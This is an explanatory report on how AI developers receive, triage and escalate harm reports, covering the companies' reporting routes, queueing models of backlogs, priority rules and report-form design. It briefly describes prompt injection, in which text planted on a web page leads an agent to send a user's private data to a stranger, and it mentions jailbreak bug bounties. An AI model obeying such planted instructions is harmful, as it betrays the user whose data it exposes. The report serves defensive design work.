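# Harm-reporting channels for deployed AI: intake, triage, escalation and outside review under heavy volume

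## What harm reports are and where they go now

A harm report is a message to the company behind an AI system about harm the system has done or could do. The sender may be a parent whose daughter got starvation diets from a chatbot, or a researcher who has found a way around a model's safeguards. A harm-reporting channel is the route a report takes until the company acts on it or decides not to. It starts with intake, which covers the form, address or button that receives the report and the information it collects. In triage, staff or software then sort reports by urgency and credibility to decide which ones a person examines first. Some reports then need escalation, which means passing them to someone with more authority, inside or outside the company.

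Web hosts, social networks and software makers ran harm-reporting channels long before chatbots existed, and AI developers' channels look a lot like theirs. This design works well enough where a chatbot resembles a website but badly elsewhere, and worst for people harmed by a conversation they took no part in.

### Who sends reports

Users are the obvious source of harm reports. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and talked with the model about self-harm and eating disorders. They reported the 20 most harmful answers separately through OpenAI's web form. They got one reply in two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, and it did not identify the report it answered. The test only counted replies to one account,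 so it can't show whether anyone at OpenAI read the other 19 reports or changed anything because of them, and a real 13-year-old would not have known either.

Other people who report harm never used the system themselves. In April 2026 a Californian woman sued OpenAI over her former partner's use of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes her allegations that he had the model write false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. She says she asked OpenAI for help in November 2025 and the company failed to stop him. Although these are allegations in a lawsuit, the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, lists the case as one where the use of an AI system directly led to harm, in *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking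 and Harassment* (2026). In this field, an "incident" is roughly an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm.

Researchers send flaw reports, which give reproducible evidence that someone can make a model or its safeguards behave harmfully. Many now concern agents, which are models that browse the web and act for the user. For example, a researcher plants text on a web page, and the agent treats it as an instruction and sends the user's private data to a stranger. OpenAI (2026) pays for such reports if the attack works at least half the time.

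A developer's own software produces reports too. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known material. When one of these flags an account, trained staff read the exchange in context, then act on it, escalate it or dismiss it. According to the lawsuit in the stalking case, OpenAI's system blocked the man's account for "mass casualty weapons" and an employee restored it (as summarised in The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*).

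Automated systems also miss things that would seem obvious to a person. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers linked more than a dozen accounts to a parent's and talked explicitly on them about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert reached the parent.

Then there are other companies, and the developer's own staff. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs its customer assistant on a model it rents, and the assistant starts telling people to take double doses. The pharmacy sees the incident, but only the developer can change the model. An engineer at the developer might spot the same thing in the logs. Other developers may need to hear of it as well, because flaws often transfer between similar systems, as Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out. They add that many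 researchers who find a flaw tell one developer, or nobody. (Some laws also oblige developers to report serious incidents to governments, which is a separate duty.)

### The routes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reporting instructions for their chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI's are on a help page, Anthropic's are in *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, and Google's are in *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Each company also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of valid flaws.

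| Route | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the product | Thumbs-down on a message, then "Safety or Legal concern"; report buttons on shared links, custom GPTs and ads | "Report" button on shared conversations | "Bad response", then "Offensive / Unsafe"; "Report a problem" in the help panel |
| By form or mail | Web form for policy violations and illegal content; separate copyright and trademark forms | Safety mailbox; form for content in Claude's answers; form for universal jailbreaks | "Report legal issue", which opens from the answer |
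| For payment | Safety Bug Bounty | Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | AI Vulnerability Reward Program |

The companies ask reporters for different things. On its *Report Content* web form, OpenAI asks for the content's web address, if it has one. It asks anyone who thinks the content is illegal to explain why in detail and, if possible, name the law. OpenAI warns that it may not be able to act on a report with too little information, and it promises an acknowledgement. Google requires people to sign in before they can rate an answer or report a problem, and users on school accounts can rate an answer but can't add a comment. Google's reviewers see the whole associated conversation. The company keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, detached from the user's account. Detaching it protects privacy but presumably makes it harder to reply to the user.

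Some of the routes look improvised. Google tells people who want to make a legal complaint about a clip from Flow, a video tool, to pick "Other" from a list of products. Google also says that an abuse report made in its office programs includes the prompts and any documents and emails that Gemini had as context. A person may therefore have to hand over private correspondence to report a fraudulent answer.

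Anthropic's safety mailbox receives many kinds of report. Anthropic invites people to write there about erroneous, biased or offensive answers. In its security policy, it excludes problems with what the model writes and directs researchers with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) to the same address. In a 2025 copy of its appeals page, it also told customers to write there to dispute a warning. So a complaint about a wrong date could land in the same inbox as a way past the model's safeguards. Longpre and Appel think an email address is the wrong tool. They want an interface where researchers can report anonymously and follow the repair, and where the company can triage reports.

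The bounties handle some reports, but their scope is narrow. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers only universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed information on biological threats, and participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme and runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms. In October 2025, Google excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections (planted instructions that can hijack agents) and alignment issues from its new programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google considers a bounty the wrong format for content problems and directs researchers to the product's feedback function, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches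 AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Researchers who have broken Gemini's safeguards therefore report it through the same channel that users use for ordinary complaints.

Users can also appeal enforcement decisions against them. OpenAI reviews such appeals, and Anthropic has an appeal form that banned users reach by logging in to the banned account. Anthropic's page currently warns that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and more email, and the 2025 copy carried the same warning. National rules have added more channels. OpenAI has a form for British users who think the company is breaking the UK's Online Safety Act, and Anthropic's *Online Safety Contacts* lists one address for government authorities and another for users in the EU.

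### Harms without a clear route

The stalking victim is the hardest case. Anthropic invites the public to report content that another user has shared publicly or that they received in an answer. Her former partner's conversations were private, so she had no message or link to report. OpenAI's form accepts reports without a link, but if OpenAI then acts on a breach of its policies, it notifies the "content owner", who here would be the stalker. The report itself stays confidential, but he may quickly guess who made it.

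Reporting channels are also poorly suited to harm that develops slowly. A user who wants to report a ChatGPT conversation starts from one message, while a delusion or a dependence may grow over months of messages that each look fine. OpenAI says it has strengthened its own detection of warning signs across long conversations, but a worried relative has no similar way to report a pattern.

The pharmacy chain in the earlier example would have to use a general support contact or a channel meant for other reporters. Anyone reporting a flaw that affects five developers has to submit it to each one separately, following each developer's rules. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI is far behind flaw reporting in software security. They propose a standard report form and a shared body to distribute reports among the affected companies.

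### How a model differs from hosted content

A photograph on a social network has an address, and the network can remove it from that address by deleting it. Notice-and-takedown law, which protects a service from liability if it removes material after a complaint, depends on this. Shared conversations, custom GPTs and forum posts are also hosted content, and they have the clearest report buttons. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* lets people report a shared conversation without signing in.

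Deleting an answer from a private chat changes only one person's chat history, and the model can give the next person much the same answer in slightly different words.

The model may also fail to repeat a harmful answer. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can give a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next. Suppose a prompt produces the harmful answer in 5% of runs. A reviewer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of never seeing the problem, and needs 59 tries to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. But if a million people send that prompt, about 50,000 get the harmful answer. This is why Longpre and Appel want flaw reports to state how often the bad output appears. OpenAI's 50% threshold for hijacked agents makes reports easier to check, but it excludes an attack that works one time in five, which would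 still be useful to an attacker with many targets.

Thousands of people may see a harmful post, and any of them can flag it. A private chat has only one human reader, who may be happy with a harmful answer and not report it, so the company has to rely on its own scanning. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that check prompts, answers and uploads. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise describes using automated detection alongside user reports for the services that EU platform law covers. In private conversations, automated detection has to find most of the harmful content, and it is hard for outsiders to notice what it misses.

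The remedies differ as well. A moderator on a social network mostly decides whether a post stays up. A reviewer at an AI developer first has to work out whether the trouble lies with the user, the model or both, because the answer determines what to do:

- A ban stops one person, at least until he opens another account, and leaves the model as it was.
- A filter on a topic protects everyone and will block some harmless questions.
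- Retraining can reach the cause, but it takes longer and may shift other behaviour.
- A referral to the police may protect a victim, at the price of exposing a private conversation.

OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to measure them against, according to Rijo (2026). A government can also act on a whole model at once, which has no equivalent in photo moderation. In June 2026 the United States, citing security concerns, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and worldwide access to Fable 5 returned only after two weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

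### Volume and collapse

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If one in 100,000 of them filed a harm report in a given week, OpenAI would receive 12,000 reports that week. This reporting rate is an assumption for illustration; one in a million would give 1,200 reports, and one in 10,000 would give 120,000. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News, so at any constant reporting rate, the number of weekly reports would have grown by a third in about seven months.

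Automated enforcement adds its own work. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, nearly 8,000 a day. It received 52,000 appeals, about 2,000 a week, and overturned 1,700 bans. In the same months it sent 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse.

A channel under this kind of load can fail in three ways. The first is that serious reports wait too long. An urgent message sits in the queue behind thousands of others, and the harm happens before a person reads it.

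Reviewers may also start to approve or reject reports without looking at them. This is harder to spot, because reports still get processed and the statistics still look normal. For example, Anthropic overturned a ban in about 3% of appeals, which could mean that its bans were nearly always right or that tired reviewers were confirming them by habit. There is no evidence that reviewers did this, but an outsider can't rule it out from the published totals and would need to re-examine a sample of the decisions.

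The channel may also close, as some bug bounties have. Closure can be partial. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. This keeps the channel open for everyone else, if the company can distinguish nuisance reporters from frightened people who write too often.

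## How a backlog forms

A backlog consists of the reports a company has received but not yet dealt with. Each week it grows by the number of reports that arrive minus the number completed. If each of the 12,000 weekly reports in the earlier illustration takes a reviewer ten minutes, the total is 2,000 hours of work, which 50 people can do in 40-hour weeks if nobody takes a break or falls ill. A team of 60 has 2,400 hours and can complete 14,400 reports. Its utilisation, the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which the team can complete it, is 83%.

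Now suppose a news story doubles the reports to 24,000 a week. The team still completes 14,400, so the backlog grows by 9,600 a week and reaches 38,400 after four weeks. If reviewers take reports in order, someone who files at that point waits about 19 days. When reports fall back to 12,000 a week, the backlog shrinks by only 2,400 a week, so the team needs 16 weeks to clear it.

NIST (2026), the American standards institute, describes a backlog in its National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. Its analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that had begun in early 2024. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST scientist Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity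 Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

### Delay below full capacity

A team can be fast enough on average and still keep people waiting, because reports don't arrive evenly. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer. Reports arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour. Review times also vary at random, and the reviewer completes an average of μ reports an hour when continuously busy. The average time from arrival to completion is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

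A reviewer who needs ten minutes per report can handle six an hour, so μ is 6. In a normal week, each reviewer in the team of 60 receives five reports an hour. The average report therefore takes 1/(6 − 5) = 1 hour from arrival to completion, including 50 minutes of waiting.

| Reports per reviewer per hour | Utilisation | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
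| 5.4 | 90% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 5.94 | 99% | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Between the second row and the last, the workload grows by 19% and the delay grows nearly seventeenfold. Delay depends on the spare capacity, μ − λ, which shrinks from 1 report an hour to 0.06. At or above 100% of capacity, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing and the delay never settles at an average.

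Facebook's planners got a similar curve from a far more detailed model. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) simulated moving one queue of flagged content to the company's reviewers in Texas. The reviewers' workload rose from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, out of 1,660 available, so their spare time fell from 59 hours to 7. The simple formula would have predicted an average turnaround roughly eight times as long. In the simulation it became about seven times as long, rising from 189 seconds to 1,343. The planners disguised the scales of their charts to protect company data, so the shape of the result is better evidence than the exact seconds.

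The formula gives each reviewer a separate queue, which is fairly realistic. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) describes random assignment to individual reviewers as common practice in content moderation, because it spreads the distressing work fairly. If all 60 reviewers share one queue, the standard formula for several reviewers gives an average wait of about seven seconds at 83% utilisation and 15 minutes at 99%. Sharing a queue is therefore a small change that keeps waits from rising sharply until utilisation is higher, but it adds no capacity to handle the 9,600 extra reports a week.

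Other assumptions fail in ways that make things worse. Harm reports vary a great deal in length, for example. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which the average wait is the product of three factors:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is utilisation, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. Suppose 95% of reports take five minutes and 5% take 105 minutes because they come with months of chat logs. The average is still ten minutes, but the wait at 83% utilisation rises from 50 minutes to 144.

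Arrivals are also less random than the model assumes. Makhijani and colleagues note that Facebook's arrival and review rates change over time, that it often has too few reviewers for the work, and that several jobs can concern the same post. If a chatbot starts giving out a wrong dose, 500 reports may arrive in an afternoon. Reviewing them would take 83 hours if reviewers opened each one separately, and far less if someone noticed that they describe one fault.

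The formulas treat the review rate μ as fixed, but it can change as reviewers tire. They may slow down, or they may speed up by reading less, which shortens the measured delay.

### Urgent reports first

Reviewers don't have to take reports in the order they arrive. In *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), Cobham worked out what happens when some classes of work go before others, using urgent and routine messages on a crowded communication channel as the example. Under one such scheme, a reviewer always finishes the report in hand, then takes the oldest urgent one, and turns to routine reports only when no urgent ones are left.

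Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the formula in steps. A new urgent report first waits for the reviewer to finish the report in hand, which takes an average time R. It then waits for the urgent reports ahead of it. If urgent work fills a share ρ₁ of the reviewer's time, this second part comes to ρ₁ times the whole wait. So W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, which gives:

W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)

A routine report has to wait for the report in hand, for everything already ahead of it, and for every urgent report that arrives in the meantime. If routine work fills a share ρ₂, its average wait is:

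W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))

With more classes, the wait for class k is R / ((1 − σₖ₋₁)(1 − σₖ)), where σₖ is the share of time taken by class k and all the classes above it.

The denominator of the first formula does not include ρ₂, so routine work can delay an urgent report only through R, the time left on whatever the reviewer is reading.

If 5% of reports are urgent, putting them first in the normal week of 12,000 cuts their average wait from 50 minutes to 9 and raises the average for routine reports from 50 minutes to 52. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* sets out Kleinrock's conservation law, which says that the average wait, with each class weighted by the work it brings, stays the same whatever the order. One class can therefore wait less only if another waits more. The added wait for routine reports is small here because few reports are urgent.

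In the week when volume doubles, utilisation is 167%, so the backlog keeps growing. Urgent work still fills only 8% of the team's time, and an urgent report waits about 11 minutes. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a version of Cobham's formula for this overloaded case, in which waits stay finite for the highest-priority classes and grow without limit for the lowest. High volume therefore doesn't excuse a company for leaving a recognised emergency unread for a week.

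The result holds only while the team has enough capacity for all the urgent work. If half of the 24,000 reports were labeled urgent, they would take up 83% of the team's time, and the wait for urgent reports would return to an hour. If 60% were labeled urgent, a backlog of urgent reports would start to form.

### The urgent report in the routine pile

The other condition is that somebody recognises the report as urgent. In a normal week, an urgent report misfiled as routine waits 52 minutes instead of 9. After four weeks of doubled volume, it joins a line of 38,400 reports. Because reviewers handle urgent work first, they get through only 13,200 routine reports a week, so the misfiled one waits about 20 days instead of 11 minutes. If triage catches 90% of urgent reports, which would be a good rate, 120 people a week still have their urgent reports misfiled as routine.

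An early queueing paper, *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (1961), recommends a middle priority group for cases that nobody can classify with certainty. The group's limits depend on arrival rates and service times. Triage nurses face the same uncertainty because they have to rank patients quickly on partial information, as *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* points out.

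Lee and colleagues' scheduler accounts for labeling errors when choosing which report to read next. It weights the damage from delay by the chance that the label is wrong, whereas a simple scheduler treats every report in the routine pile as routine. If 1% of the routine pile is really urgent, and delay does 200 times as much damage to those reporters, then the average damage from delay in that pile is about three times what the label suggests. In their simulation with ten classes, this rule did better than the best of 672 configurations of a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning. It requires the company to know how often its classifier errs and to quantify the damage from delay.

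A cruder safeguard is to let priority rise with waiting time, so that an old routine report eventually overtakes a new urgent one. *Time Dependent Priority Queues* describes a range of such rules, from Cobham's fixed classes to first-come-first-served. In a long overload, this safeguard can delay urgent reports. Even if urgent reports gain priority 100 times as fast as routine ones, a routine report that has waited 20 days goes ahead of an urgent one that has waited four hours.

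### Feedback loops

Slow channels also add to their own workload. *Customer service* (2024), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives an example from the tax authority, HMRC. HMRC classed 72% of its phone calls in 2023–24 as "failure demand", meaning calls caused by its own failures and delays, calls from people chasing progress, and calls caused by callers' errors. The share was up from 65% in 2018–19, and the average wait for an adviser rose from 5 minutes to nearly 23 over the same period. Because the 72% includes calls caused by customers' mistakes, a more useful figure here is the share of calls requesting a progress update, which was at least 13%.

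If the same share (13%) of messages to the team of 60 came from people asking about a report they had already sent, and each took ten minutes to handle, 12,000 real reports would become about 13,800 messages. Utilisation would rise from 83% to 96%, and the average time to completion in the single-reviewer model would rise from one hour to four. That delay would prompt more people to write again. If repeats reached one message in six, the team would be at full capacity even with no additional harm to report. A frightened parent who waited as long for an answer as CCDH's testers did would probably write again. An automatic receipt with a case number and a realistic estimate of the wait might save more work than it creates.

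Reviewers can create a second feedback loop. Bartolucci and Vivo model staff who check drafts written by an AI system. As the queue grows, each minute spent on one draft delays more people, so the efficient response is to check fewer drafts and to check them less closely. Some of the errors they miss come back later as complaints and corrections, which lengthen the queue again. In the model, the quality of the team's work can fall even when each reviewer behaves sensibly, though Bartolucci and Vivo did not observe real reviewers.

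Automated filing may produce another feedback loop. Writing a harm report used to take time, which kept the volume down. A language model can write a plausible one in seconds, while a reviewer still needs ten minutes to reject it. A company that receives too many of these will have software read them first. Senders then have less reason to take care, since no person may see the report, and more reason to submit several versions until one gets through. Honest reporters have to pass the same filter. NIST is already developing automated systems to cope with its growing volume. Whether the whole loop will occur in harm reporting is still a guess.

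### Software in front of congested reviewers

Most research on "learning to defer", where software hands difficult cases to a person, assumes that person is always available. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, instead has cases wait in a queue for reviewers.

In their model, posts arrive on a social network. The software sees only a post's type, such as whether it contains a sensitive word, and has an estimate of how harmful posts of that type tend to be. It makes three decisions:

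- whether to leave the post up or take it down for now;
- whether to send it to the reviewers' queue;
- which waiting post a reviewer reads next.

A reviewer sees how harmful the post really is and reverses the software's decision if it was wrong. Until that review, a wrong decision does damage in every period of the post's lifetime.

Platforms typically send a post to a human reviewer if its harm score falls between two fixed limits. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed limits don't adjust to how busy the reviewers are. Under their rule, the software sends a post for review only if the loss that review is expected to avoid, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of posts of that type already waiting. The software therefore sends many doubtful posts for review when the queue is short, but only those where a mistake would cause a large loss as the queue fills.

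They measure each policy by its regret, the average extra loss compared with an idealised plan that has the same limited staff. If software decides everything, or if every post goes to a human, regret grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. Under their rule, it grows no faster than the square root of that time. In a simulation of 500,000 periods, an average of 0.6 posts arrived per period and reviewers could complete 0.45 at good times and 0.1 at bad ones, so the system was always overloaded. Their rule's regret stayed close to zero. Five alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to arrivals and staffing but ignored the length of the queue.

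Lykouris and Weng's other finding matters more for harm reports. The software learns only from cases that a human has reviewed. In a second simulation, one version never sent a particular type of post to a reviewer, because the queue for another type was always longer. Of the posts it skipped, 95% were harmful, but without reviews the software couldn't learn this. Their remedy is to have reviewers give priority to one post at a time from the types the software hasn't learned enough about. A developer could do the same with reports its software would dismiss.

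The model fits harm reports imperfectly. It assumes that reviewers are always right and that every unreviewed post has a sensible fallback, since software can take the post down. A report about a stalker has no such fallback, because if software doesn't queue it, the victim gets no help.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. The best rule is to pass on a question when the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the loss from a review, which includes the delay to later questions. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 units. With an empty queue, a review might count as 5, so the system passes on every question it is less than 95% likely to get right. If a long queue raises the loss from a review to 30, the threshold drops to 70%, and an answer with a 20% chance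 of being wrong goes out without review. In a test on 50,000 medical questions, ignoring the queue did no harm while the experts kept pace, but caused large losses once cases piled up.

The rule is efficient given the penalties someone has entered. A company that sets the penalty for a missed emergency too low will get an "optimal" system that dismisses emergencies when it is busy. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies the related choice of how much effort a chatbot should put into each task before a human takes over, when nobody knows in advance how often the chatbot succeeds.

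### Comparing the remedies

To stop the backlog from growing when 24,000 reports arrive each week, the company needs to have more than 100 reviewers, reduce intake to fewer than 14,400 reports a week, or spend less than six minutes on each report. It can also combine smaller changes.

Hiring is the most dependable remedy, and the first few reviewers beyond the number needed to keep up with incoming reports reduce delays the most. At 12,000 reports a week with separate queues, a report takes an average of eight and a half hours to complete with 51 reviewers and under two hours with 55. Adding another ten saves about an hour. But hiring and training take time, and a surge may be over before the new reviewers start.

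Limiting incoming reports relieves a backlog quickly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, caps total review time, for example at 100 hours a week. It then adjusts the cost of entry, like a congestion price, until the admitted work fits under the cap. This may suit companies that submit thousands of items, but a price on harm reports would also deter the people with the least time and money, whose reports are not the least serious.

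HMRC, the UK tax authority, restricted intake by closing its Self Assessment helpline for three months in 2023, which freed 350 staff and helped with backlogs elsewhere. It judged the closure a success because tax returns and payments held up. But the National Audit Office found that HMRC's plans hadn't quantified the effect on customers, and that HMRC didn't know how many of the callers it steered towards its website had solved their problem there. A tax authority can at least see when returns stop coming, but an AI developer that closes a reporting form can't tell from the drop in reports whether the harm stopped or people gave up.

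A team can safely spend less time on each report if the time it cuts was being wasted. NIST, for example, no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the submitter has already supplied one. AI assistance is harder to judge. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's conditions, it can help an overloaded team keep up only if checking the draft and repairing any errors the check misses takes less human time than doing the work by hand, and only if enough of the work is done with AI. If a reviewer checks an AI summary in three minutes, and 5% of reports come back and take another 40 minutes each, the average is five minutes per report. At 24,000 reports a week, the team of 60 then keeps up only if it handles more than 80% of reports this way. If 10% come back, the average rises to seven minutes, and the team falls behind even if it uses AI summaries for every report.

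Better ordering is the easiest change and the one to make first, because it starts protecting urgent reports on the first day of a surge. The order still needs to be chosen with care. Virtamo notes that taking the shortest jobs first gives the lowest average wait. A company might be tempted to improve its statistics this way, but the parent with months of chat logs would be left until last.

Ordering reports by priority does not shrink the backlog, so someone has to decide what happens to the reports at the bottom. NIST did this openly in April 2026, when it published criteria for what its analysts process first and moved the unprocessed flaws from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled". It acknowledged that the criteria may miss some serious flaws and gave an email address where anyone can request a review of a particular one. Those requests also go into a queue, and NIST will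 schedule them "as resources allow".

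## Intake: the report form and separate queues for different reporters

Triage can only put an urgent report first if the report shows that it is urgent, and that depends largely on the form. A bad form can also put people off reporting altogether. The company's statistics won't show this, because a half-finished form never enters the queue.

The EU regulates such forms in its Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on online platforms. Article 16 requires hosting services, which store material that users supply, to let anyone report material they consider illegal. The reporting mechanism must be "easy to access and user-friendly" (quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 16 DSA*). A shared ChatGPT conversation falls under Article 16 more clearly than a private answer does, but the article's requirements are a sensible minimum for both.

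### From finding the form to hearing back

A reporter first has to find the channel. On Facebook and Instagram, users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, took the preliminary view that both services broke the rule on simple reporting (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to EUbusiness, the Commission objected to unnecessary steps, additional demands and "dark patterns" (deceptive interface designs). EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* argues that platforms designed burdensome forms to discourage reports.

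Intent is hard to prove from outside, and the Commission settled the matter without a final ruling. On 30 November 2026, it legally bound Meta, which owns both services, to promises the company had made, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out, so some users may see the old forms until the end of March 2027. Users must be able to reach the new tool within two clicks.

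If a reporting channel is hard to find, only determined people will use it. People who don't use an AI developer's product won't see a report button inside it, so they need a public page that works without an account. Some will need to talk to a person as well. Article 12 of the DSA requires a contact point where users can choose a means of communication that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, as the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán (2024) explains.

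The form should next ask for a category, because otherwise someone has to read every report to find out which team should have it. Meta must replace its demand for a legal explanation with a list of common categories, such as fraud and illegal goods, and must separate reports of illegal content from reports about its own rules. But a frightened person may choose the wrong category, and a misfiled urgent report can wait for weeks. Asking everyone whether anyone is in danger now would catch many of these reports. Some people will answer yes to get a faster reply, so a yes should get the report a quick look but not a guaranteed place at the front of the queue.

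The third step is evidence, which the reviewer needs to check the report. Article 16 calls for the "exact electronic location" of the material, such as a web address, plus other identifying information where necessary (text from Better Regulation, a legal database). For a private chat, a report button in the chat can attach the conversation's identifier automatically. An outsider can supply text instead. In the stalking case, OpenAI could have searched for the wording of the clinical-style reports that the man allegedly sent round.

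After submitting a report, the reporter should get an acknowledgement with a reference number. Article 16 requires the acknowledgement, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Submitting a report of illegal content*. Without a number, each follow-up looks like a new report, and a reply may be useless to someone who has sent several reports, as CCDH's testers found.

Last, the reporter should learn the outcome. Article 16 requires the company to communicate its decision and the ways to challenge it. People who hear nothing may conclude that reporting is pointless, and they can't correct a reviewer who misunderstood them. But the company sometimes has to withhold details. A stalker could paste in a message and ask whether his former partner wrote it with ChatGPT, and even "we found the conversation" would tell him. When a report concerns someone else's private account, the reply should confirm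 that a person has reviewed the report but reveal nothing about the account.

### The flaw report and the incident form

Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a standard flaw report in 2025, mainly for researchers. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the report includes the system involved, timestamps, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policies the flaw violates and tags that help set priorities. Some fields are filled in automatically on submission, and others are optional.

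*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) offers a form for reporting events that have already happened. The form is meant for an outside body, which would give each case a number so that reporters can add follow-up and final reports as they learn more. For each date, the reporter ticks "known", "estimated" or "unknown".

| Information | Flaw report | Incident form | Main use |
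|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Policies violated; priority tags | Who or what was affected, how, and the type of harm | Sorting |
| Behaviour | Description of the flaw | What the system did or failed to do | Sorting and investigation |
| System | The system concerned | Model name and version, intended and actual use, connected tools | Name for sorting, the rest for investigation |
| Time | Timestamps | Start, detection and end dates | Investigation |
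| Repetition | Steps to reproduce; how often the bad output appears | No separate field | Checking the claim; investigation |
| Reporter | Anonymous submission possible | Name, affiliation and role; contact details optional | Choosing a queue; follow-up |

Engineers use the flaw report to reproduce a model's failure, while the incident form helps investigators work out what happened to a person and has fields for suspected causes, such as faulty data or gaps in company policy. A developer needs both because a researcher who finds a jailbreak may have no victim to describe, and someone who was injured may not know how to get the model to repeat its answer.

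Sidhu and colleagues' incident form would be hard for an injured person to complete. It has 17 starred fields, presumably the compulsory ones, including the reporter's surname, the model version and the suspected contributing factors. The description of what the system did and the contact details are not starred. A worried parent can describe what happened and leave a phone number but won't know the model version. The form also has no question about whether anyone is still in danger. It fits poorly with the paper's own principle that reporters should first be asked only for what they can reasonably provide. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that little work has been done on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report.

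A first report could be much shorter. Suppose the pharmacy assistant from the earlier example advises a man to double his dose, and his daughter writes to the developer of the model:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The pharmacy's chat assistant told my father to take two blood-pressure tablets because he had missed one. He took them and fainted. |
| Is anyone in danger now? | He is home from hospital. Other customers may be getting the same advice. |
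| What kind of harm? | Physical |
| When? | 3 November 2026, about 6 pm (estimated) |
| Which system? | The assistant in the pharmacy's app. Model and version unknown. |
| What can you show us? | A screenshot of his question and the answer. He agreed to share these two messages. |
| Has it happened again? (optional) | I asked the same thing five times the next day. Twice it said to double the dose. |
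| How can we reach you? (optional) | By email |

The first three answers on the form are enough to send the report to the front of the queue. With the time, the name of the app and the pharmacy's help, the developer can find the conversation in the logs and identify the version. Two bad answers in five tries give only a weak estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. They do show that the bad answer can recur, and a reviewer can run the prompt a few hundred times to get a better estimate.

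### Who a strict form keeps out

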